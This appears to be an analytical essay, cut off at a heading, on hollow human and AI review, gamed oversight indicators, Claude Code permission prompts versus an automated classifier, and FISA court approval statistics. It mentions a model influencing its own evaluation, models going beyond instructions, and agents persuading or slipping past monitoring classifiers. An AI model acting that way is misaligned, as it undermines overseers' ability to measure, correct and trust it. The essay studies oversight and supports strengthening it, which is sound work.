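# Performative dissent and gamed oversight metrics in AI approval processes

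## Approval gates, the signs of an empty review, and what happens when a sign becomes a target

An approval gate is a point at which a process may not continue until named people have agreed. Software companies require approval for changes to their code, hospitals require it before the first incision, and police in many countries need it before they may tap a telephone. In artificial intelligence, gates range from a coding program's request for permission to run a command to a developer's meeting to decide whether to release a new model. Reviewers should examine what they are asked to approve and refuse it if it is unsound, but they can also agree without examining it. Nobody can observe attention directly, so managers, regulators and outside critics rely on things they can count, such as how often reviewers refuse, how many objections the minutes record, and whether somebody ticked every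 box. A reviewer who knows what is being counted can produce the expected results without doing the review.

A gate also has to be able to stop something. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write and execute code, warns that an approval step may only record a click, without giving the reviewer any power to change the action that follows. It recommends testing a gate by following one proposed action from approval to its lasting effect and injecting the failures the gate is supposed to handle. The test checks whether the reviewer gets the evidence, whether a refusal blocks every route to the action, and whether an action that changes after approval needs a new one. The author's own approval queue failed this audit, partly because of a fault that careful review could not fix. The software assembled its commands without validating them, so the command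 that ran could differ from the proposal under review.

### Why a successor model is hard to approve

A successor model is a new AI model that an earlier one helped build or test. Its reviewers may be unable to check that work themselves because there is too much of it or it is too difficult for them, and the evidence they rely on instead may have passed through an AI system first.

The volume of work to review is already a practical problem. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, says that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May, and that human code review had become a bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes before they are merged, and Anthropic's figures for Claude's success rate on coding tasks come from a Claude judge. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI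 research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Monitoring of the AI agents that do this work is also largely automated, with one system flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and about 50 cases a week reaching a person.

There are decent reasons to work this way. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, bugs that capable engineers had missed. But a person who approves a successor model under these conditions is largely judging summaries that an AI system may have written, selected or scored. The tests can also come from an AI system. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post, points to a passage in the system card of Claude Opus 4.6 (the document in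 which a developer describes a model's tests) where Anthropic discloses that, under time pressure, it used the model to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged there that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence its own measurement in this way. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic raises a broader worry that models which powerful organizations use heavily might adversely influence those organizations' decisions, though it rates the overall risk as very low.

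A second difficulty remains even if no model has a hidden aim. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets it out with a model from the older literature on software reliability. Let *b* be the probability that the builder leaves a flaw in a given task, and *t* the probability that the checker misses the flaw if it is there. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that a flaw gets past both is

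$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is the covariance, which is positive when builder and checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks the builder errs 2% of the time and the checker misses 10% of flaws; on hard tasks the figures are 18% and 50%. The averages are 10% and 30%, and multiplying them gives 30 escaped flaws per thousand tasks. The actual figure is 46, because both builder and checker fail more often on the hard tasks.

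Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the two figures, here about 1.5, for every pair of builder and checker, instead of assuming that models from different vendors are independent. He expects a shared origin, such as the same training data or model family, to raise the ratio. Studies of pairs of programs and of models judging models suggest the same, but nobody has yet measured the effect across building, defending and testing together, and he labels it a hypothesis. Human approvers can have the same problem. Someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view can adopt its blind spots along with its conclusion, which makes the human approval a less independent check than it appears on the organization chart.

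### Hollow review

A review is hollow if a flawed submission has the same chance of approval as a sound one. This is true of a reviewer who approves everything, and of one who refuses every tenth file regardless of its contents. A conscientious committee that cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one also holds hollow reviews, however long they take, so the definition does not require laziness or bad faith. Most real cases will be a matter of degree, which depends on how far the share of flawed submissions the reviewer stops (the catch rate) exceeds the share of sound ones the reviewer stops (the false-alarm rate).

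*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a paper on models that train repeatedly on their own output, defines nearly the same idea mathematically. In its "rubber-stamp regime", an AI reviewer gives essentially the same acceptance score to all the code that the current model is likely to generate. Such a reviewer might still reject gibberish, or bad code from another source, but it cannot separate good from bad among the submissions it actually receives. So it seems better to call a review hollow with respect to a particular stream of work, and a reviewer's good results on one stream may not carry over to another.

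Reviews can also become empty gradually. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and describes several causes. Reviewers come to over-trust output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests for approval reduce their scrutiny to a reflex. Over time, they may lose the skills they need to disagree. Because all of this can happen long before a failure gets through, a clean incident record is weak evidence that the reviews are sound.

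### The signs that researchers have proposed

Two papers from 2026 propose signs to watch for instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires and, among other remedies, proposes monitoring how overseers behave. Ghanem names seven conditions for a competent human review and gives at least one indicator for each. Both papers reason from earlier research on automation, and neither tested its indicators. There is also no agreed standard for judging these indicators. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications and found that the technical literature measures errors and bias, while the governance literature measures neither oversight nor redress.

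The right-hand column below gives ordinary explanations that would leave the same trace.

| Sign | What its proponents take it to show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals or overrides | The reviewer is not reviewing, if the machine is known to make errors (Ghanem) | Weak proposals drop out before they reach the gate |
| Review time falls while approvals hold steady, or does not rise with complexity | Attention and analysis are waning (Mitchell and colleagues) | Practice, or better-prepared files |
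| Disagreement declines over time or as the work gets harder | Growing acquiescence (Mitchell and colleagues) | The AI system has improved |
| Few requests for more information when stakes rise | The reviewer has probably stopped reviewing (Mitchell and colleagues) | The file already holds the answer |
| Missed planted errors | Degraded judgement (Mitchell and colleagues); lost vigilance (Ghanem) | The planted error is unlike anything that occurs in real work |
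| No judgement on record from before the machine gave its own | The reviewer may be adopting the machine's view (Ghanem) | The reviewer formed a view and did not write it down |

The first sign depends on how many submissions are flawed, a number people tend to leave out. If 5% are, the chance that 200 in a row contain no flaw is less than one in 20,000, so a reviewer with 200 approvals and no refusals has almost certainly let a flawed one through. If one in a thousand is flawed, the chance is about 82% and the same record is unremarkable. Ghanem includes the condition that the machine's *measured* error rate must be above zero, and without it the sign means very little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how much time AI saves once someone has to check its work, found an innocent example of such a record. An AI drafter produced 140 briefs with no natural errors, enough to put its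 error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At those stakes the review could have been dropped, but the experimenters knew this only because they had counted the errors.

The same study lends some support to the sign about questions. When its AI reviewers were told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true figure, they looked something up in all 40. Across the whole experiment, the reviewers corrected the draft's wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they consulted a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors they missed were in reviews where they never consulted such a line. The reviewers were models, not people, and the task contained a line that settled the matter, which the file for a release decision may well lack. But the experiment is a fairly clean demonstration that believing errors are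 rare can lead to an empty review by reducing a reviewer's effort, without reducing their ability.

Planted errors look like the best of the six, since whoever planted them knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues treat a miss as direct evidence. A catch is less conclusive, because a reviewer who finds the planted errors may still miss natural ones, for the reason already given about streams of work. *Counting the Bandages* notes that planted defects can overstate detection; it planned to compare its planted defects with natural errors but found none. Anyone who learns the set of planted errors can also prepare for it, so Ghanem wants the set protected and rotated.

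### What happens when a sign becomes a target

Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the monitoring data for performance evaluation, and that the measures on their list are subject to Goodhart's law. They do not connect the two warnings, but performance evaluation is a common way for a sign to become a target.

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England. Central bankers had noticed stable statistical relationships involving the money supply and had started using them to guide policy. Goodhart observed that any such regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The most quoted version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion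 in 1976 from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. His examples included school tests, which can be a fair guide to learning until teachers teach to them.

If a release board must record six objections a quarter, the count stops being informative, and members spend time composing objections when they might have been reading.

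*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which the link between a measure and the thing it stands for can break. In the *regressional* variant, the measure reflects luck as well as real quality, so selecting on it selects partly for luck. A developer that fills its release board with the reviewers who refused most last year gets some careful people and some who happened to draw a bad batch. In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Reviewers who refuse 8% of submissions may well catch more problems than those who refuse 2%, but a reviewer who refuses 60% while trying to rank first is mostly stopping sound work.

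In the *causal* variant, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. For example, careful reviewers take longer, so a manager sets a minimum of twenty minutes per review, and reviewers leave files open for twenty minutes without reading them any more carefully. In the *adversarial* variant, someone who knows about the measure exploits it for their own aims. A team that wants its model approved might learn that the board has too few refusals on record, and submit an extra proposal that nobody wants for the board to reject.

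Only the last of these involves deliberate deception, so an indicator can become unreliable even when everyone is honest. The remedy depends on the cause. More data reduces the effect of luck in the regressional case, but it does nothing about the team with the decoy proposal.

Written accounts of a review have much the same problem. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. A model can write that it will read each file individually, then either do so or fetch all the files in one batch, and the text is the same either way. Nine human raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which the model had done. The paper classes this as a case of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and claims that the gap is built into any training scheme that rewards the text but leaves the behaviour unconstrained. It recommends checking the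 log of the model's actions. A release board's minutes can likewise state that members considered the evaluation results whether or not they did, and the board may have no log of what its members opened.

### Performative dissent and its neighbours

Performative dissent is disagreement that someone expresses so that others will see or count it, without intending it to affect the decision. One form is the manufactured rejection, in which a board improves its record by refusing a proposal that nobody wanted to pass, such as the team's decoy. Another is the scripted objection, which a participant prepares in advance, usually with its answer, so that the minutes show a challenge and a satisfactory reply. Several other kinds of behavior look like performative dissent from outside.

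Dissent is authentic when the speaker actually disagrees. In May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). The staff survey behind the argument had problems with sample size, question wording and framing, METR wrote, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This objection would have been just as authentic if Anthropic had ignored it, so whether dissent changes outcomes is a poor test of sincerity, although a gate where dissent never changes anything is probably empty for other reasons. A better sign is that METR gave specific reasons, which readers can check and Anthropic could act on.

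A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a proposal. If the assignment is open, nobody is deceived, because everyone in the room knows that the objections may not be the advocate's own. The purpose is to affect the decision by testing it. An assigned objection is therefore inauthentic but not performative. It can become performative if the advocate learns that the organization only wants the minutes to show that someone objected.

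A reviewer who cannot tell good work from bad, and who fears letting bad work through, will also reject a lot, but sincerely. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) shows how misleading the resulting rejection rates can be, using AI models that checked answers and sent some back for revision. A model reviewing its own work caught a larger share of errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but was the only one to raise accuracy significantly. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. In 15 of the self-reviewer's 18 wrongful rejections, the rejection did no damage only because the model under review gave the same correct answer again. A manager who saw only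 rejection rates would have ranked the self-reviewer as the most rigorous.

One way to separate these cases is to look at the reasons given. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects a flawed recommendation and names the criterion it violated. Without that condition, an overseer that is suspicious of everything scores well by accident. The measure would expose a board that refuses at random, as well as much honest over-caution. It would be less effective against a scripted objection, because someone who prepares both the objection and its answer can choose a real but minor flaw.

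The definition is hardest to apply when a reviewer believes her objection but has another motive for filing it. Suppose the chair of a release board reports once a year how many objections each member has filed. One member thinks the tests for hacking misuse used too few attempts. She expects to lose, so in another year she would have let it go, but this year she is two objections short and files it. Her dissent is authentic because she believes what she wrote, yet it also sounds performative because she wrote it to be counted. It can be both, since the first term concerns what a person believes and the second what she is trying to do. The test is whether she wants the objection to have any effect. If the developer replies with two lines of reassurance and she pursues the point, or withholds her agreement until more tests arrive, she is dissenting in the full sense, even though the count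 prompted her. If she is content to see the item closed, the dissent is performative even though every sentence in it is true.

Her case also supports counting objections. Her colleagues now have a true and relevant objection that they would not otherwise have had, and one of them may act on it whatever her reasons were. But readers of the annual report can no longer assume that an objection came from a member who was worried enough to speak up, since the member may have objected only because the year was nearly over.

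### Decoupling and the ritual of audit

Sociologists described the organizational side of this long before AI models needed approval. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders consider them proper, and that these procedures often fit badly with the work. Organizations cope by decoupling the two. They keep the formal structure for outsiders to see, let people do the work in whatever way gets it done, and avoid inspecting it too closely. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) applied a related idea to the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors who could not examine an activity itself examined the organization's system for controlling it, and the audit became partly a ritual that produced comfort. A more recent article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes the same gap by distinguishing the control that a policy states,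 the mechanism that would make it operate, and the evidence that it did. An approval record may show that someone approved without showing what they had seen or whether they had evaluated anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that such symbolic oversight can create an illusion of control, and that the individual overseer may then be blamed for failures. Critics of airport screening describe a similar problem as security theater, and lawyers describe one as cosmetic compliance. Power also described a second outcome, colonization, in which the audit does affect the work and people reorganize what they do around producing things that an auditor can check. A decoupled release board files its minutes and carries on as before, while a colonized one puts real effort into making its objections countable.

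## Permission prompts in Claude Code: how often people approve and how often they catch a danger

A release board may meet a few times a year, but a programmer using a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs code, can be asked for approval a hundred times a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses permission prompts of this kind, and Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to them.

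Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. The user sees the proposed command and approves or refuses it. Users who tire of the prompts can click "don't ask again", write rules that allow whole classes of commands, or switch the prompts off.

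*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) put the approval rate for prompts at 93%, so if the two figures are comparable, the share of refusals more than halved in five months. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, or the models may have proposed fewer commands that users would want to refuse. The 97% also excludes everything that ran without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

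Anthropic published the August figures when it was about to make auto mode the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model (the classifier) reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic argued that manual review had become a habit, and it had run an experiment to test how well that review worked.

### The planted test

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but were not told which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

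The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
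| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that the testers caught few of the commands the classifier missed. They refused 5.2% of the commands it let through, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. This is the positive covariance in Ghanem's formula, though it makes little practical difference here because the testers missed most of the commands anyway. Adding a tester's refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might read prompts more carefully if they saw three a day instead of a hundred, but the experiment did not test this.

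### Habituation to approval prompts

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Researchers had already documented habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, for computer security warnings.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, however, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. People who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how the timing of the swap was chosen. Habituation is still the most likely explanation for much of the drop, partly because programmers say it happens to them.

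Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this is probably an underestimate. One interviewee who reads each request called it exhausting. Another said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

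In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a slower kind of review. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, a total of 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Comments dropped most among the reviewers who became more approving. General leniency doesn't explain the rise, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. But the agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

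Review time can be a misleading sign of care. In the researchers' data, the median wait between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. They think the changes were probably sitting in a queue, but a manager who read the longer wait as more careful review would have concluded that reviewers had become much more thorough.

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this in a model of a reviewer who tires. Past some point, each additional request reduces scrutiny by more than the added coverage makes up for. This result comes from modeling, not from observing people, and the turning point depends on how quickly the simulated reviewer tires.

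### Why the approval rate could not show this

Anthropic writes that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. The planted test is much stronger evidence of this than the approval rate, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They refused about 27% of all prompts, roughly nine times the rate in Claude Code. Much of that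 difference arises because the experiment included many more bad proposals, with more than a third of the actions deserving refusal.

Suppose two of every thousand commands are dangerous. The number is invented, but the conclusion holds for any small share. The table shows what four reviewers would do with a thousand prompts.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped, of 2 | Harmless commands refused, of 998 | Approval rate |
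|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Stops every danger and refuses nothing else | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangers, refuses 3% of the rest | 0.3 on average | 30 | 97% |
| Has the catch and false-alarm rates of Yan's participants | 1.2 on average | 59 | 94% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who reads nothing differ by a fifth of a percentage point, and both are higher than those of real users. At this danger rate, if a user refuses 3% of prompts, at least 28 of every 30 refused commands aren't dangerous. People have good reasons to refuse such commands. The command may be a clumsy way to do the job, or the user may have changed their mind about the job itself. Because most refusals are about something other than danger, a change in their number is weak evidence about safety.

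The same users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they read the plans or at least react to them, but doesn't prove that they are vigilant. Sending a plan back may simply be how they edit it. Plans also give users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, carries much less information than a plan or a preview of changes to a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. Some of the apparent inattention at these prompts may be a reasonable response from users who couldn't have judged the command anyway. This explanation is weaker for the planted test, where Anthropic describes the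 commands as clearly dangerous.

### What a rejection quota would do

An employer might read the 97% figure, conclude that its programmers aren't reviewing the prompts, and require each programmer to refuse at least 10% of them. Anthropic imposes no such quota, and neither its experiment nor Yan's tested one, so what follows is based on reasoning alone.

To reach a 10% refusal rate, a programmer who now refuses 30 prompts in a thousand must refuse another 70. The least disruptive choices are commands that she recognizes as harmless and that the agent can easily repeat or replace, such as running the tests again. Refusing those stops no additional danger. If she picked the extra 70 at random from the prompts she now approves, she would stop about 7% of the dangerous commands she now lets through, and a catch rate of 13.6% would rise to about 20%. Her refusal rate for harmless commands would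 also rise by about 7 percentage points, because random refusals don't distinguish harmless commands from dangerous ones.

She can also manufacture a rejection by asking the agent to delete a folder and then refusing the permission prompt. In the log, this would look like an alert user stopping a destructive command.

A quota for refusing permission prompts, such as one in ten, would penalize programmers who read carefully and find nothing wrong. Usually none of the ten commands is dangerous, so programmers would practice finding passable objections, and the extra refusals would slow down the work that the agent was supposed to speed up. The best argument for a quota is that it might make some people read the prompts to find the worst one, which seems plausible for a few days.

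Limits on runs of approvals have a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues recommend flagging reviewers with long runs for a second inspection. This is sensible if nobody is trying to avoid the flag, but a reviewer who knows the threshold can break the run with one refusal.

Tests with planted commands are harder to game in this way because somebody else decides what counts as a catch, and refusing harmless prompts earns no credit. A programmer judged only on these tests could still refuse everything that looks faintly alarming, so the employer would have to count false alarms too. She could also learn to recognize the planted commands. Airport security has faced that problem for years, along with the difficulty of spotting rare targets.

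### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran this study while arguing that its own product should replace the human reviewer. The numbers may still be accurate, but Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason to check what the comparison leaves out.

The testers had little to lose because they weren't working in their own code or on real projects, and paid participants who want to finish have good reason to keep clicking. Similarly, in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% may therefore understate what a programmer would catch on a system she is responsible for. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. With more than a thousand participants,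 sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the main doubt is whether these people in this setting resemble ordinary users.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse all prompts, they were more than four times as likely to stop a dangerous command as a harmless one, so their review was weak but still helped. If they refused 13.6% of harmless commands too, their review didn't distinguish between the two. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier evaluation, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic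 examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic concluded at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on.

The August post also reports data from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are consistent with the experiment but add little to it, because a model did the grading and users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to be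 serious.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation causes fatigue and that auto mode is the better arrangement. He notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the planted test.

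Yan's experiment is the closest comparison, and its participants were far better at catching bad actions (59.6% against 13.6% in Claude Code). They had a short session, plain-language descriptions and no coding task to return to, and bad actions came up often enough that participants could expect them. The low figure in Claude Code therefore probably reflects the conditions under which its users review prompts more than the ability of human reviewers in general. Yan also found that fewer prompts did not guarantee better decisions. Participants who first wrote standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40.3% among those who were asked about every action. This comparison is imperfect because the rules affected which actions led to prompts. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement,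 including the one that blocked the least, so a reviewer's confidence is also a poor indicator of how well oversight is working.

### From a command prompt to a release decision

A release board decides only a few times a year, so the steep decline over 50 prompts does not apply directly to it. Its members have days to read documents written for them, and no half-finished program is on hold until they approve. Unlike the testers, they may also have a strong commercial reason to approve. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of what a release board would miss.

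The problem with the approval rate does apply to a board, and it is worse there, because the board's last six decisions are far too few to tell careless approval from a run of sound models.

Habituation can also affect a release decision indirectly, through the many small approvals that come before it. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, so when Claude works there on the software behind a later Claude model, a classifier handles much of the action-by-action approval. In March, that classifier was also running on a Claude model. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. This removes one way for the agent and the classifier to fail together, but it doesn't remove the blind spots that Ghanem expects related models to share.

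## The US surveillance court: a rejection rate near zero and a new count of modifications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorizes secret wiretaps and searches in the United States, approves an even larger share of requests than users of Claude Code do. By the traditional count, its approval rate stayed above 99% for decades. In 2013 critics called the court a rubber stamp because of that rate, and its presiding judge responded with a different figure, the share of requests that change because of the court's questions. Two government offices now publish very different yearly counts. Auditors have also reviewed some of the files behind approved requests and found errors that would not show up in either count.

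Congress created the court in 1978. To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the phone line, account or building it wants to monitor. An order against a US person (roughly, a citizen or permanent resident) lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it. Eleven federal judges take turns serving for a week at a time. They hear only the government's side, and targets rarely challenge the orders.

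The charge that the surveillance court is a rubber stamp spread in June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the National Security Agency. Tuccille (2013) made it in a Reason magazine headline, *Even Rubber Stamps Are Less Approving Than the Court Overseeing NSA Surveillance*. Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, gives the figures behind the charge. Agencies submitted 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied eleven, about one in 3,000. For 2013, Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which the court denied none and modified 34.

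### From draft to final application

Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, replied in two letters to members of Congress. In the first, written on July 29, 2013, he explained that the approval rate covered only the last step of a longer process. He enclosed that letter with his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*.

The government normally has to send the court a "read copy", a nearly final application without the required signatures, at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A court staff attorney checks whether it meets the legal requirements, often phones the Justice Department's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis for the duty judge that includes any weaknesses. The judge reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the attorney relays to the government. The judge may be ready to approve the request as it stands, or may want more information,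 a hearing, or conditions such as a shorter period of surveillance. The government can then add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged, or decide not to file it. The yearly statistics counted only signed, final applications.

This process hides most refusals. When a judge signaled that an application would fail, the government could drop the draft, which the old count did not record, or narrow it before filing, which the old count recorded as an approval. An AI developer that counted only the votes at its final release meeting would likewise miss any model that a team had withdrawn or changed after an informal warning.

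Walton wrote in July that in a typical week the court sought more information or changed the government's terms in a "significant percentage" of cases, and that it had recently begun to track how often. In October, Walton (2013) reported the first result, which was that 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September had changed substantively because of the court's inquiry or action. He counted changes to the information the government provided and to the powers the court granted, but not corrections of typing errors. Wakeman (2013), in *More FISC Details*, cited this figure alongside the yearly approval rate of over 99%. Both figures can be correct because the court can approve an application after it has been changed.

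Walton admitted that the 24.4% rests partly on judgment. Most of the exchanges are informal, so someone has to decide whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it. The court was also counting its own work, during a summer when critics were accusing it of approving applications without scrutiny. Walton saw every reason to think the quarter was typical of earlier years, but the court had only just begun counting and had no earlier figures for comparison.

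In June 2015 Congress made this kind of count compulsory. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, the USA FREEDOM Act requires the office to publish how many applications the court receives, grants, modifies and denies each year, and how often it appoints an outside adviser (an amicus curiae).

In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified if the court substantively changes the order that the government proposed, even at the draft stage. The court might impose a new reporting requirement, change the description of a target, shorten the surveillance, or alter the minimization procedures (the rules that limit what agencies may do with information about US persons). If the court approves some targets, places or methods but not others, the office counts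 a denial in part. It counts a denial in full even if the government never filed a final application because it learned that the court would not grant the draft as proposed, so the statistics now include refusals that previously went uncounted.

The office's count is narrower than Walton's in one respect, since it covers changes to the proposed order but not to the application that supports it. If a judge asks for better evidence that the target uses a certain phone, and the government supplies it, the order stays the same and the office counts a plain approval, even though that may be where the court did its most useful work. The 24.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the later figures.

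### Two official counts for 2025

For 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) printed both counts of surveillance and search applications in one report to Congress.

| | Justice Department | Administrative Office |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the application | Final | Proposed |
| Total | 254 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive change | Not stated | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
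| Denied in full | None reported | 3 |

The department gives its eight modifications for the 250 applications that included electronic surveillance. The other four asked only for physical searches.

The court changed about 3% of applications by the Justice Department's count, but changed or refused 39% by the Administrative Office's. The two offices counted nearly the same number of applications (254 and 257), but they start from different versions of each application. Suppose the government's draft asks for 90 days of surveillance, the judge signals that she will allow only 60, and the government files a final version asking for 60, which she signs. The Justice Department counts an unmodified approval because the judge granted everything in the final version, while the Administrative Office starts from the draft and counts a modification.

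This is even clearer in the figures for business records, a separate kind of request for documents and other items. The government made three such requests in 2025, and both offices use that total. The Justice Department reports that the court modified none, while the Administrative Office reports that it modified all three.

The Administrative Office lists three applications as denied in full, a category that includes drafts the government abandoned, and these probably account for the gap between 254 and 257. The Justice Department explains the two methods in its report and presents the courts' figures as necessary context, so it isn't hiding the larger number.

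The Administrative Office reported that the court modified or partly denied 79 of the 307 surveillance and search applications it decided in 2024, or 26%, and denied none in full. The rise to 39% in 2025 could mean that the judges became stricter or that the government's drafts got worse, and the totals can't distinguish between the two.

### Why a strict court might refuse almost nothing

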